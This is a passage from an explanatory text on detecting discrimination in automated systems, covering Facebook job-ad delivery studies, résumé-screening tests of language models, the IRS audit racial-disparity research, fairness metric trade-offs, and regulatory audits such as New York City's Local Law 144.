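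Researchers tried to even out a job advertisement's delivery to men and women by running a separate campaign for each and paying whatever each cost. The platform rejected the advertisement because federal law against discrimination does not allow employers to target a job advertisement at one sex.

### Separating price, content and qualifications

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested the price explanation by experiment. They ran the same Facebook advertisement for the same audience and varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached with very low budgets and fewer than 45% with high budgets. This is what one would expect if women cost more to reach.

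Content had a larger effect. With identical targeting, an advertisement about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80% male, and one about cosmetics an audience that was over 90% female. Ali and colleagues tested whether viewers' reactions caused this by making the images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the advertisements differently depending on the hidden image. Viewers could not have reacted to images they could not see, so software must have classified the images and predicted who would like them.

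Advertisements for lumber work produced the most extreme results for real jobs, reaching an audience that was 90% male and 72% White. Advertisements for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Facebook did not report race, so the researchers built their audience from North Carolina's voter records, taking White voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. They could then infer someone's race from the region where that person saw the advertisement.

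*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes a test designed to control for qualifications, because a platform could reply that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. The researchers advertised pairs of jobs that required similar qualifications, at employers or in industries with different proportions of women. The two advertisements in each pair ran at the same time and for the same audience, so qualifications, time of day and competition from other advertisers affected them equally. The table shows the share of women in the relevant workforce and the number of trials, out of three, with a statistically significant difference in delivery.

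| Job | More women | Fewer women | Facebook | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Instacart (over 50%) | Domino's (2%) | 3 | 0 |
| Software engineer | Netflix (35%) | Nvidia (19%) | 3 | 0 |
| Sales associate | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships) | 3 | 1 |

On Facebook, women made up a larger share of the audience for advertisements from the employer that already had more women. Differences in qualifications do not easily explain this result, but men and women might differ in their interest in the two employers. Some of the workforce figures are rough, and the one for Domino's comes from a British report, although the advertisements ran in North Carolina.

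The researchers also changed the goal they gave Facebook, from finding likely applicants to reaching as many people as possible. The differences shrank but remained significant in at least two of three trials for every job. An employer's choice of goal can therefore add to the skew, but Facebook's system produced some of it under either goal.

LinkedIn's results are less conclusive than they look. The one significant trial is weak evidence, since nine tests at the 95% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The trials were also small. In one of them, among showings where the researchers could infer the viewer's sex, women accounted for 49% for Domino's (233 of 474) and 54% for Instacart (232 of 426). That gap of five points is in the predicted direction, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 12. In the same audience, the sales advertisements differed by six points in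 the opposite direction. The pattern looks like chance, but these trials could not have ruled out a moderate skew. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they were calculated as if every showing were independent, and one person may account for several.

### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

These experiments took place in or before 2021, and Meta has since changed how it delivers housing, job and credit advertisements in the United States. In Europe, outside tests have led to formal findings of discrimination. The campaign group Global Witness ran job advertisements on Facebook in several countries in 2022 and 2023. It used real vacancies from the job site Indeed, with neutral pictures and wording, as a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann explains in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). MediaLaws'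 *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs that men typically hold, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher.

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had engaged in prohibited indirect discrimination, roughly the European counterpart of disparate impact. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains the reasoning. The institute accepted that the outside test established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to refute but failed to. The institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for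 stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, calling the system indirect discrimination based on sex. It also recommended that Meta ensure its job advertisements do not discriminate (NDTV, *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*). Meta rejected the ruling in early November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Neither decision binds Meta as a court judgment would.

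The test behind the Dutch ruling was a weaker experiment than that of Imana and colleagues, because mechanics and preschool teachers need different qualifications and the advertisements' audiences may also have differed in interest. In reply to an earlier British complaint, Facebook had said that it tries to show people the advertisements that will interest them most. But the Dutch procedure only required the complainants to show a disparity strong enough to call for an answer from Meta, not to rule out every innocent explanation. Cofone and Strandburg recommend a similar standard.

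Meta also said, in a statement that MediaLaws quotes, that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by sex. This does not answer the complaint, which is about what happens after the advertiser has targeted everyone.

### Résumé tests of language models

The same method works on the language models that employers now use to read applications. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar texts are. They put different names on more than 500 real résumés, compared them with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations, and treated the closest matches as the candidates a recruiter would see.

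White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the statistical tests, and Black-associated names in 8.6%. In the tests for sex, men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% and women's names in 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage in every test. Because these are percentages of tests, they show how consistently the models favoured certain names. They don't show how many applicants would lose an interview, which also depends on how recruiters respond to the ranking.

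Later results are mixed. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with copies that had no name, to distinguish a penalty for one group from a bonus for another. The fast version of Google's Gemini scored an underqualified résumé lower when it had a name, whether a man's or a woman's. The fast version of Anthropic's Claude scored a well-qualified human resources résumé higher with either kind of name. The fast version of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, scored that résumé higher only with women's names. A slower version of ChatGPT scored the underqualified résumé higher only with names associated with Black applicants.

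The first two effects are not evidence of a gap between men and women, because both sexes' scores moved in the same direction. The other two favour groups that Wilson and Caliskan found to be disadvantaged. The studies used different kinds of model, tasks and résumés, any of which might explain why their results disagree. An employer therefore cannot use a result about "AI" in general to predict how its own product will behave, or even which group the product might disadvantage.

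The result of a test can also depend on which output it examines. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 profiles of fictitious Italian graduates and asked for a suitable job, an industry and three adjectives to describe each person. Changing the person's sex had no statistically significant effect on the jobs (p = 0.27) or the industries (p = 0.38), but it did affect the adjectives (p = 0.002). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if sex had no effect. The test detected no difference in jobs or industries, but one may still exist. Since the adjectives differed for otherwise identical people, an employer that asks the model for written summaries should test those as well as any scores.

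### What an outside test can miss

A fictitious CV may not resemble the applications a program normally receives, and an auditor who submits CVs one at a time may not reproduce how an employer uses the program. If the program ranks applicants and the recruiter reads only the top ten, a tiny difference in score can determine whose application is read when there are many applicants, but have no effect when there are few. A paired test of fairness also doesn't measure how well a program judges applicants, so a program that scored them at random would pass.

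Names are imperfect signals of race. A first name can also suggest social class or age, so a response to the name may not be a response to race. For this reason, *Bias in the Tails* treats its race and gender labels as shorthand for what a name signals, not as anyone's true identity. Many Black applicants also have names that reveal nothing about their race. A test based on distinctive names may overstate how much names harm these applicants and miss the harm that comes through their addresses or schools.

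An auditor learns only about the groups in the test. Ali and colleagues could compare only Black users with White users and men with women. Testing race and sex separately can also hide differences between combinations of the two. Suppose a program recommends 60% of White men and Black women, but 50% of White women and Black men. With equal numbers in each group, the rates are 55% for both races and both sexes, so the program looks fair on either measure. Testing every combination produces more false alarms. Eight groups make 28 pairs, so at the usual 95% level an auditor should expect one or two false alarms even from a program with no bias.

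The system may also change during or after the test. Platforms learn from the advertisements they deliver, so Imana and colleagues used a fresh audience for most trials so that one trial wouldn't influence the next. Vendors also update their models, sometimes without telling customers. An audit result therefore needs a date and a version number, and someone has to repeat the test after each update. This is expensive for advertisements, since Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on their experiments and Imana and colleagues spent close to $5,000 on theirs in 2021.

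An outside test can establish an effect without finding its cause. In 2015, Datta and colleagues showed that Google accounts marked as female received fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs, but they could not tell whether Google, the advertisers or the users caused the difference. Varying further factors one at a time, as Ali and colleagues did with budgets and invisible pictures, can narrow the possibilities. Even access to the code might not reveal the cause. Lambrecht and Tucker think that a regulator who read the delivery algorithm in their case would have found only an instruction to keep advertisers' costs low, and would not have foreseen the gap without knowing what other advertisers pay to reach women.

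## Measuring a disparity with incomplete records

An investigator who has records of an agency's or a bank's real decisions doesn't need to invent applicants. But those records often omit which group each person belongs to, and they rarely show what would have happened to the people the system did not select. Both kinds of information were missing when researchers studied whether the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, and it usually learns how much tax someone failed to report only by auditing them.

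### Guessing who belongs to which group

Analysts often infer a person's group from their name and address. Suppose an agency selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B, with 1,000 people in each group, and that the analyst's guesses are wrong for 20% of each group. The 1,000 people labelled A then include 800 true members of A and 200 members of B. If the errors have nothing to do with whom the agency selects, the measured rates are

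labelled A: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%

labelled B: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 22%.

The errors shrink a true gap of ten points to a measured gap of six. An analyst who knows the error rate can recover the true gap by dividing six by 0.6, the difference between 80% and 20%.

That correction fails if the errors are related to the outcome. In the next table, the guesses are still wrong for 20% of each group and the true rates are still 30% and 20%. But the agency now selects people more often if their names and addresses look typical of group A, whichever group they belong to. This could happen if such people tend to be poorer and the agency concentrates on the poor.

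| Selected by the agency | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| True members of A | 248 of 800 (31%) | 52 of 200 (26%) |
| True members of B | 48 of 200 (24%) | 152 of 800 (19%) |
| **Everyone with that label** | 296 of 1,000 (29.6%) | 204 of 1,000 (20.4%) |

The analyst sees only the bottom row, a gap of 9.2 points. Dividing by 0.6 gives 15.3 points, which is far too high.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, had to solve this problem for the entire United States. The team included IRS and Treasury economists. They began with a standard method that estimates the probability that a person is Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the odds start at 12 to 88. Suppose a taxpayer's surname is three times as common among Black people as among others, the first name is twice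 as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in that neighbourhood. Multiplying the odds by 3 × 2 × 4 gives 288 to 88, a probability of 77%.

The multiplication assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race. Elzayn and colleagues call this assumption strong and probably false, but they got similar results using neighbourhood alone. Their estimates put 77% of taxpayers at a probability of 10% or less and 4.4% at 90% or more. Nearly a fifth of taxpayers fall in between, and sorting them into two groups would have discarded the uncertainty in their estimated probabilities.

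### Two estimates with the truth between them

The researchers kept the probabilities and used them in two ways. The first is a weighted average, in which a taxpayer with a probability of 77% counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. If *b* is the probability and *Y* is 1 for an audited return and 0 for any other,

audit rate for Black taxpayers = sum of *b* × *Y* / sum of *b*

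audit rate for others = sum of (1 − *b*) × *Y* / sum of (1 − *b*).

In the table above, *b* is 0.8 for everyone labelled A and 0.2 for everyone labelled B. The weighted rates are 27.76% for group A and 22.24% for group B, a gap of 5.5 points.

The second estimate comes from drawing a straight line through the audit rates plotted against *b* and extending it to *b* = 0 and *b* = 1. In the table, the rate rises by 9.2 points as *b* rises by 0.6, so the estimated gap is 15.3 points. The true gap of ten points lies between the two estimates.

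Elzayn and colleagues proved that, in a large sample with accurate probabilities, the true gap will lie between the two estimates if two conditions hold on average:

- Among people with the same estimated probability, the agency audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The weighted average misses this part of the gap, so it is too low.
- Among people of the same race, the agency audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. The line wrongly attributes this difference to race, so it is too high.

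Both conditions are plausible for tax audits. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried people who claim children may face more audits. Some research also links distinctively Black names to lower incomes, and the IRS audits some low-income groups heavily. The researchers tested the conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina's voter register, which records voters' self-reported race. Both conditions held there for taxpayers as a whole, and voter records from six other states gave similar results.

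Without such conditions, the data would support few conclusions. Elzayn and colleagues report that an earlier method, which makes no such assumption, could not even establish which group the IRS audited more.

### Audit rates in 148 million returns

The main analysis covered about 148 million returns for the tax year 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 for ordinary audits. By the weighted estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The line gave a gap of 1.34 points. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. With so many returns, chance matters very little, and the range is wide almost entirely because people's race is unknown. Returns from other years between 2010 and 2018 gave comparable results.

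Much of the gap involves the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and the IRS audited claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. Among claimants, the IRS also audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. In the researchers' main calculation, this difference among claimants accounted for 70% to 73% of the overall gap. Other reasonable ways of dividing up the gap put the share between 32% and 83%.

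These audits can be hard on claimants. The IRS conducts nearly all the audits by mail, and in about two-thirds of cases it withholds the refund until the audit ends. Claimants who don't reply typically lose the money.

### The law on recording sensitive traits

Asking people their race would be more accurate than guessing it, but it would create files that somebody could misuse. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation guards against such misuse by restricting the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and several other traits. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the restriction extends to data that reveal such a trait indirectly, so an organisation can't safely avoid it by inferring ethnicity from surnames. The restriction doesn't cover sex or age, so bias against women or older people is easier to test for than bias against an ethnic minority.

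Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the EU AI Act's exception for bias testing, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The law firm DLA Piper explains that the new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only as far as strictly necessary and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot achieve this effectively. The EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in January 2026 to keep the exception narrow, the National Law Review reports, and the final agreement reinstated the "strict necessity" standard (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

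The condition about other data should matter less for measuring disparities than for some other tests. A provider may be able to run paired tests on invented applicants, but invented people have no later outcomes, so the tests cannot show whether real patients with the same score are equally ill.

Separating duties can reduce the risk of misuse. Treasury staff matched the voter records behind a firewall, away from the main analysis, and left out everything about voting and party. Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told the Senate in May 2023 that the agency used estimated race only to study past audits and would never use it to choose whom to audit. A company can similarly give data on protected traits only to a testing team, and not to the people who build or use the model.

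### When outcomes are known only for the people selected

If Black claimants underreported more tax, that could explain their higher audit rate without bias. Ordinary audit records can't show whether they did, because of a problem called selective labels. The IRS has audit results only for the 1.45% of claimants it selected, and it selected most of them because something looked suspicious.

Treating those people as typical can seriously mislead an analyst. Suppose an agency audits members of group A on weak suspicion but members of group B only on strong suspicion. It might find errors in half of the audited returns from group A and 90% of those from group B, even if both groups make errors equally often. An analyst who looked only at audited returns would conclude that group B was less honest.

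Random selection removes the problem. Each year the IRS audits a random sample of returns almost line by line, in order to estimate how much tax goes unreported. Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and combined them with the ordinary ones. For claimants of one race who underreport a given amount,

audit rate at that amount = overall audit rate × (share of audited claimants with that amount) / (share of all claimants with that amount).

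The random audits supply the last quantity, which no other record contains. In an invented example, the IRS audits 3% of a group's claimants. Of those audited, 20% underreported by $2,000 to $3,000, but the random audits show that 15% of all the group's claimants did. The audit rate for claimants in the group who underreport by that amount is then 3% × 20/15, or 4%.

Elzayn and colleagues divided claimants into 11 bands by the amount they underreported, starting with people who underreported nothing. Black claimants tended to underreport more than others, but their estimated audit rate was higher in every band, so differences in underreporting could not explain the whole gap.

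Other organisations can also gather random samples, at some cost. An employer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom its program rejected, and a bank could make small loans to a few people below its threshold. The samples need to be fairly large. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen rejected applicants do well, the true share could be anything from about 5% to 18%, which is too imprecise to reveal a modest difference between groups. Random selection would be indefensible in some settings, for instance if a court released dangerous defendants at random.

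Even for people the system selected, the recorded outcome may be wrong. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes this problem at the IRS. The agency judges its selection system mainly by the "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no extra revenue. When a taxpayer doesn't answer the audit letter, the IRS disallows the claim and counts the audit as having found a change. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. Because the agency plans new audits partly from past results, it may keep selecting the kinds of people who don't answer letters, whether or not their claims were valid.

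### How the choice of objective reversed the gap

The IRS keeps the details of its selection system secret, but government documents show that its main program for auditing claimants, the Dependent Database, is meant to find people who claim refundable credits they are not entitled to. That aim is narrower than finding people who underreport tax.

Two hypothetical claimants show how much the difference matters. One wrongly claims a nephew who lived elsewhere and receives $3,000 too much in credits. The other hides $60,000 of business income, which brings $2,000 in undeserved credits and saves $12,000 in tax. A program that ranks claimants by overclaimed credits puts the first one higher, but a program that ranks them by all underreported tax puts the second one higher, by $14,000 to $3,000.

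Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate both objectives. They ranked returns first by the amounts that audits had found, as if the IRS had perfect foresight, and then by the predictions of a model with largely the same information as the IRS. Each time, they selected 1.45% of claimants, the actual audit rate. The table gives their weighted estimates.

| How the system selects claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting per selected return |
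|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Overclaimed credits, perfect foresight | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| All underreported tax, perfect foresight | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Selecting returns by predicted overclaimed credits nearly reproduced the actual disparity, while selecting them by predicted total underreported tax reversed it. The returns selected the second way also had about 70% more underreporting on average.

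Black claimants tend to make different errors from other claimants. By the weighted estimate, 26.6% of Black claimants and 16.3% of others claimed a dependant they did not qualify for. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure contributes, because an unmarried person generally can't claim a partner's child even if they help support the child. Such mistakes affect credits, which have a maximum, but there is no maximum on hidden business income. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

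The objective explains only part of the gap. An algorithm that predicted overclaimed credits perfectly would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, a little over half of the actual 1.96. Some of the rest probably comes from prediction errors that differ by race. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimed child is the taxpayer's, and information about the father is missing more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

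There are some reasonable arguments for keeping the existing objective. The government classes these credits as highly prone to improper payments, and about a quarter of the money paid out through the Earned Income Tax Credit goes to people who don't qualify for it. Audits of these claims are also cheap, at about $23 for an ordinary claimant's return and $370 for one with substantial business income, according to Elzayn and colleagues. Switching objectives would raise the share of business returns among audited claimants from 3% to 93% and make the audits nearly ten times as expensive in total, although the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. In the short run, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer people.

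These points justify some attention to credits, but not an exclusive focus on them. Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other underreporting. The researchers also simulated a compromise in which the agency kept its existing share of business audits and changed only the ranking. This produced audits with a higher proportion of Black taxpayers than the full switch, but a lower one than the actual system.

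The reversed gap also needs a justification. If the IRS used predictions to pursue the broader objective, it would audit non-Black claimants at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants. With perfect foresight, the ratio would be 2.2. If the purpose is to recover unpaid tax, that 2.2 ratio reflects real differences in who owes the most. The rest of the gap comes from uneven prediction errors, which this time disadvantage claimants who are not Black.

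### Why the measures conflict even with complete records

Even with better records, the IRS would have to decide what equal treatment means. Its officials believe that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Like equal error rates, this standard compares people who did the same thing, whereas calibration compares people who received the same score. As in the hiring example, a system generally can't satisfy both if the groups have different base rates, meaning the outcome is more common in one group than in another.

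The dispute over COMPAS made this conflict famous. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among Florida defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as White ones. The following invented figures, for 1,000 defendants in each group, show the trade-off in removing such a gap from a calibrated tool.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 500, of whom 300 reoffend (60%) | 250, of whom 150 reoffend (60%) |
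| Low score | 500, of whom 100 reoffend (20%) | 750, of whom 150 reoffend (20%) |
| **Base rate** | 40% | 30% |
| **False positive rate** (high score, among those who do not reoffend) | 200 of 600 = 33% | 100 of 700 = 14% |
| **False negative rate** (low score, among those who reoffend) | 100 of 400 = 25% | 150 of 300 = 50% |

More people in group A than in group B get a high score, and 40% of those people will not reoffend. A person who will not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to get a high score in group A as in group B.

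A court could equalise the false positive rates by treating 57% of the high-scoring defendants in group A as low risk. It would then miss 68% of the people in group A who reoffend, up from 25%. Defendants labelled "low risk" would have a 35% chance of reoffending in group A and a 20% chance in group B.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) point out in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* that error rates can differ between groups even when the model is the best possible one for each group. But if people with the same score have different average outcomes in different groups, the model is predicting less well than it could for at least one group. This calibration failure is therefore clearer evidence of a fault in the model than unequal error rates are, provided that the recorded outcome is the right one. Rearrest, for instance, is an imperfect measure of reoffending because it also depends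 on where the police look.

The conflict explains why a well-made system may still have some difference in error rates. It does not excuse the IRS, because the agency chose the objective, and the direction of the tax disparity changed depending on the objective.

### The tax agency's response

The IRS quickly accepted the main finding. In his May 2023 letter, Werfel wrote that the agency was considering whether to look for a broader range of tax problems beyond overclaimed credits. By September, the IRS (2023) reported that internal work had confirmed the general result. It promised far fewer postal audits of refundable credits, said it had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and announced two pilots of other selection methods.

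TIGTA found that the division responsible for most audits of the credit opened 183,607 in the 2023 fiscal year and 86,521 in 2024, a drop of 53%. This should narrow the overall gap between Black taxpayers and others, but halving the number of audits does not by itself change the ratio among claimants. If both of the 2014 rates halved, to 1.50% and 0.52%, the IRS would still audit Black claimants at 2.9 times the rate of other claimants.

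The selection method has changed more slowly. A new scoring model largely replaced the old one for returns processed from 2024, but it still works within the Dependent Database. One pilot, which began in August 2024, uses machine learning to choose returns with doubtful business expenses, which tests part of the researchers' proposal. A second pilot keeps the narrower objective of predicting errors in credit claims and aims to predict them more accurately.

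TIGTA mainly criticized the IRS for setting no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS had done a preliminary analysis of the new model's effect by race but thought it was too early to report the result. It agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. GAO had earlier found that some of the program's risk scores differed by sex and dated from 2001. GAO's latest updates, from January 2025, list all six of its recommendations as open, including one for guidance on checking the system for bias.

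Political support for the work then weakened. The Trump administration put the staff of the Treasury's Equity Hub on leave within days of taking office in January 2025, and its order against diversity programmes probably stalled efforts to fix the disparity, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025). New audits of individual returns fell by 30% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years as the IRS lost staff (CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025*), but the drop does not show whether selection became fairer. The annual monitoring that the IRS promised depends on race estimates from its research and analytics unit, which in early 2025 lost 63 employees who worked on AI (The Washington Times, 2026).

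## Getting access to a secret system

Elzayn and colleagues could measure the audit gap because their team included government economists with access to tax returns. Someone who suspects a company's hiring program or a bank's credit score usually has much less access. What they can find out depends on what the owner discloses, voluntarily or under a legal order.

### Four levels of access

| Level | What the investigator has | Questions it can answer |
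|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The ability to submit cases and see the results | Does changing a name or an address change the result? |
| Decision records | Real inputs, scores and decisions, with each person's group and later outcomes | Does one group fare worse? Do people with the same score have the same outcomes? |
| Documents and training data | Specifications, contracts, validation reports and training examples | What does the system predict, and whose past decisions did it learn from? |
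| The model itself | The ability to run, alter and retrain it | Which input or objective produces the gap, and would another version shrink it? |

Investigators who have the model still need the other kinds of access. If they have a hiring model but no applications, they can't calculate its selection rates, because those depend on who applies. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the American health score by combining patients' records with knowledge of what the score predicted. Investigators who demand "the algorithm" may therefore meet the most resistance without getting the most useful evidence.

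### The case for secrecy

A vendor may spend years finding out which facts about applicants predict good work. If it has to publish its model, a rival can copy the model and charge less, because the rival has no research to pay for. Vendors who expect this will do less research, so employers will have worse tools.

Applicants may also exploit what they learn. Suppose half the applicants for a job would do it well, and that 60% of those people and 20% of the others list volunteer work on their CVs. Among applicants who list it, 75% would do the job well, so a program can reasonably reward it. If the employer publishes this rule and everyone adds a line about volunteering, the figure falls to 50%. The rule then no longer helps the employer choose, and applicants who really volunteered lose their advantage. People who can afford coaching may also learn the rule first, which would put poorer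 applicants at a new disadvantage.

Privacy is another reason for secrecy, since training data often consist of real people's files. Companies might also test their products less if opponents could use every bad result in court.

### What a company can safely disclose

Cofone and Strandburg accept that these costs can be real but think they justify much less secrecy than companies claim. In their analysis, disclosure seriously increases gaming only if four conditions hold:

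- The system relies on a loose stand-in for what the decision-maker wants to know.
- The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
- Changing it costs them little enough to be worthwhile.
- The change improves their score without making them more suitable.

The line about volunteering meets all four conditions. Age fails the second, because nobody can change it. Learning a programming language that the job requires fails the fourth, because it makes the applicant a better candidate. Applicants also can't change a system's objective or its training data, so a company can describe those without helping anyone game the system.

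Trade secrecy normally has a limit, because competitors may take a product apart or invent the same thing themselves. That limit largely doesn't apply to decision systems, because their results are scattered among many people and often only the company that uses the system can evaluate them together. Secrecy can therefore last much longer than a developer needs to recover its costs. Cofone and Strandburg add that when a public agency commissions a custom system, the contract price already pays for the development.

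They would start with an "error profile", which shows how often a system errs in each direction and for each group. In the hiring example, the program wrongly rejected 8% of suitable applicants from group A and 11% from group B. Publishing those two figures would not help an applicant raise a score or a rival copy the model. If the figures looked suspicious, a regulator could order further disclosure, perhaps only to an auditor. The profile can also reveal that a program rejects far too many good applicants. An employer may accept such a program because it pays for a bad hire but never sees what it lost by rejecting a good one.

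An employer usually can't calculate the false negative rate because it doesn't see how rejected applicants would have performed, a problem known as selective labels. Selection rates are available but give weaker grounds for suspicion. The company also chooses which applicants and months to include. Even so, it is sensible to start with the facts that are easiest to disclose, and a company that refuses to publish even its error rates can't plausibly claim that doing so would help people game the system.

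### Are algorithms easier to examine than people?

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A manager who turns down a woman can give a plausible reason and may sincerely believe it. An investigator can't show that manager the same application a thousand times under different names and get a fresh judgement each time, but can run this test on a model in minutes. The investigator can also read the model's objective, inspect its training data and measure how much less accurate a different choice would have made it. They say this depends on the law requiring organisations to keep the necessary records and let investigators examine them.

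Critics can reply that outsiders seldom get those records. A plaintiff's lawyer can at least question a manager under oath, but a vendor may refuse to hand over its model or may have replaced the version that scored the plaintiff. This objection doesn't refute Kleinberg and colleagues, who describe what would be possible under suitable rules, but it does mean that an algorithm is easier to examine than a person only where somebody has the power to obtain the records.

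### The Apple Card investigation

A regulator with that power can also clear a system of suspicion. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar experience. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, replied that it did not know applicants' sex when it made its decisions. This did not rule out bias, because other inputs can serve as proxies for sex.

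New York's Department of Financial Services demanded the bank's records. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a review of thousands of pages of documents and data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Women and men with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes, and the department found no violation of fair lending law. Lenders assess each person separately, and someone who mainly uses a spouse's account may have a shorter credit history. Some couples had assumed that sharing finances gave them the same credit record. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

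This evidence is far better than a few couples' comparisons of their credit limits, but comparing people with similar credit scores assumes that the scores measure creditworthiness equally well for both sexes. If scores underrate women whose household accounts are in their husbands' names, those women will get low limits, but so will men with the same scores, and the comparison will not reveal the bias. To detect it, an investigator would need repayment records showing whether women default less often than men with the same score.

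### Mandatory audits in New York City

The Apple Card inquiry began only after well-known people complained. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, instead requires regular bias audits. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The employer must also notify applicants. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the penalty at up to $1,500 a day per violation.

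The auditor calculates the ratio of selection rates used in the old four-fifths guideline. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit compares groups by sex, race and combinations of the two, so it can miss bias by age or disability. For the hiring program, the summary would show the ratio of 0.83 but not how many suitable applicants the program rejected. Even if the ratio were worse, the law would not require the employer to correct it.

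An overall figure can also hide a disparity. Stanford University research cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) found that a hiring tool can pass an aggregate audit while systematically screening out particular groups. This could happen, for example, when an audit pools data from several employers. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of group A and 40% of group B at one employer, and 40% of group A and 60% of group B at another of the same size. The pooled rate is 50% for both groups, even though group B's rate at the first employer is only 0.67 times group A's.

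*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to applicants. The missing summaries don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that published no summary has no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring the law.

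The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had relied mainly on complaints, which is a poor method when applicants may not know that an employer used a tool.

### The European right to an explanation

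People in the European Union can demand some information themselves. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and to human intervention. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the right to this information in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her insufficiently creditworthy.

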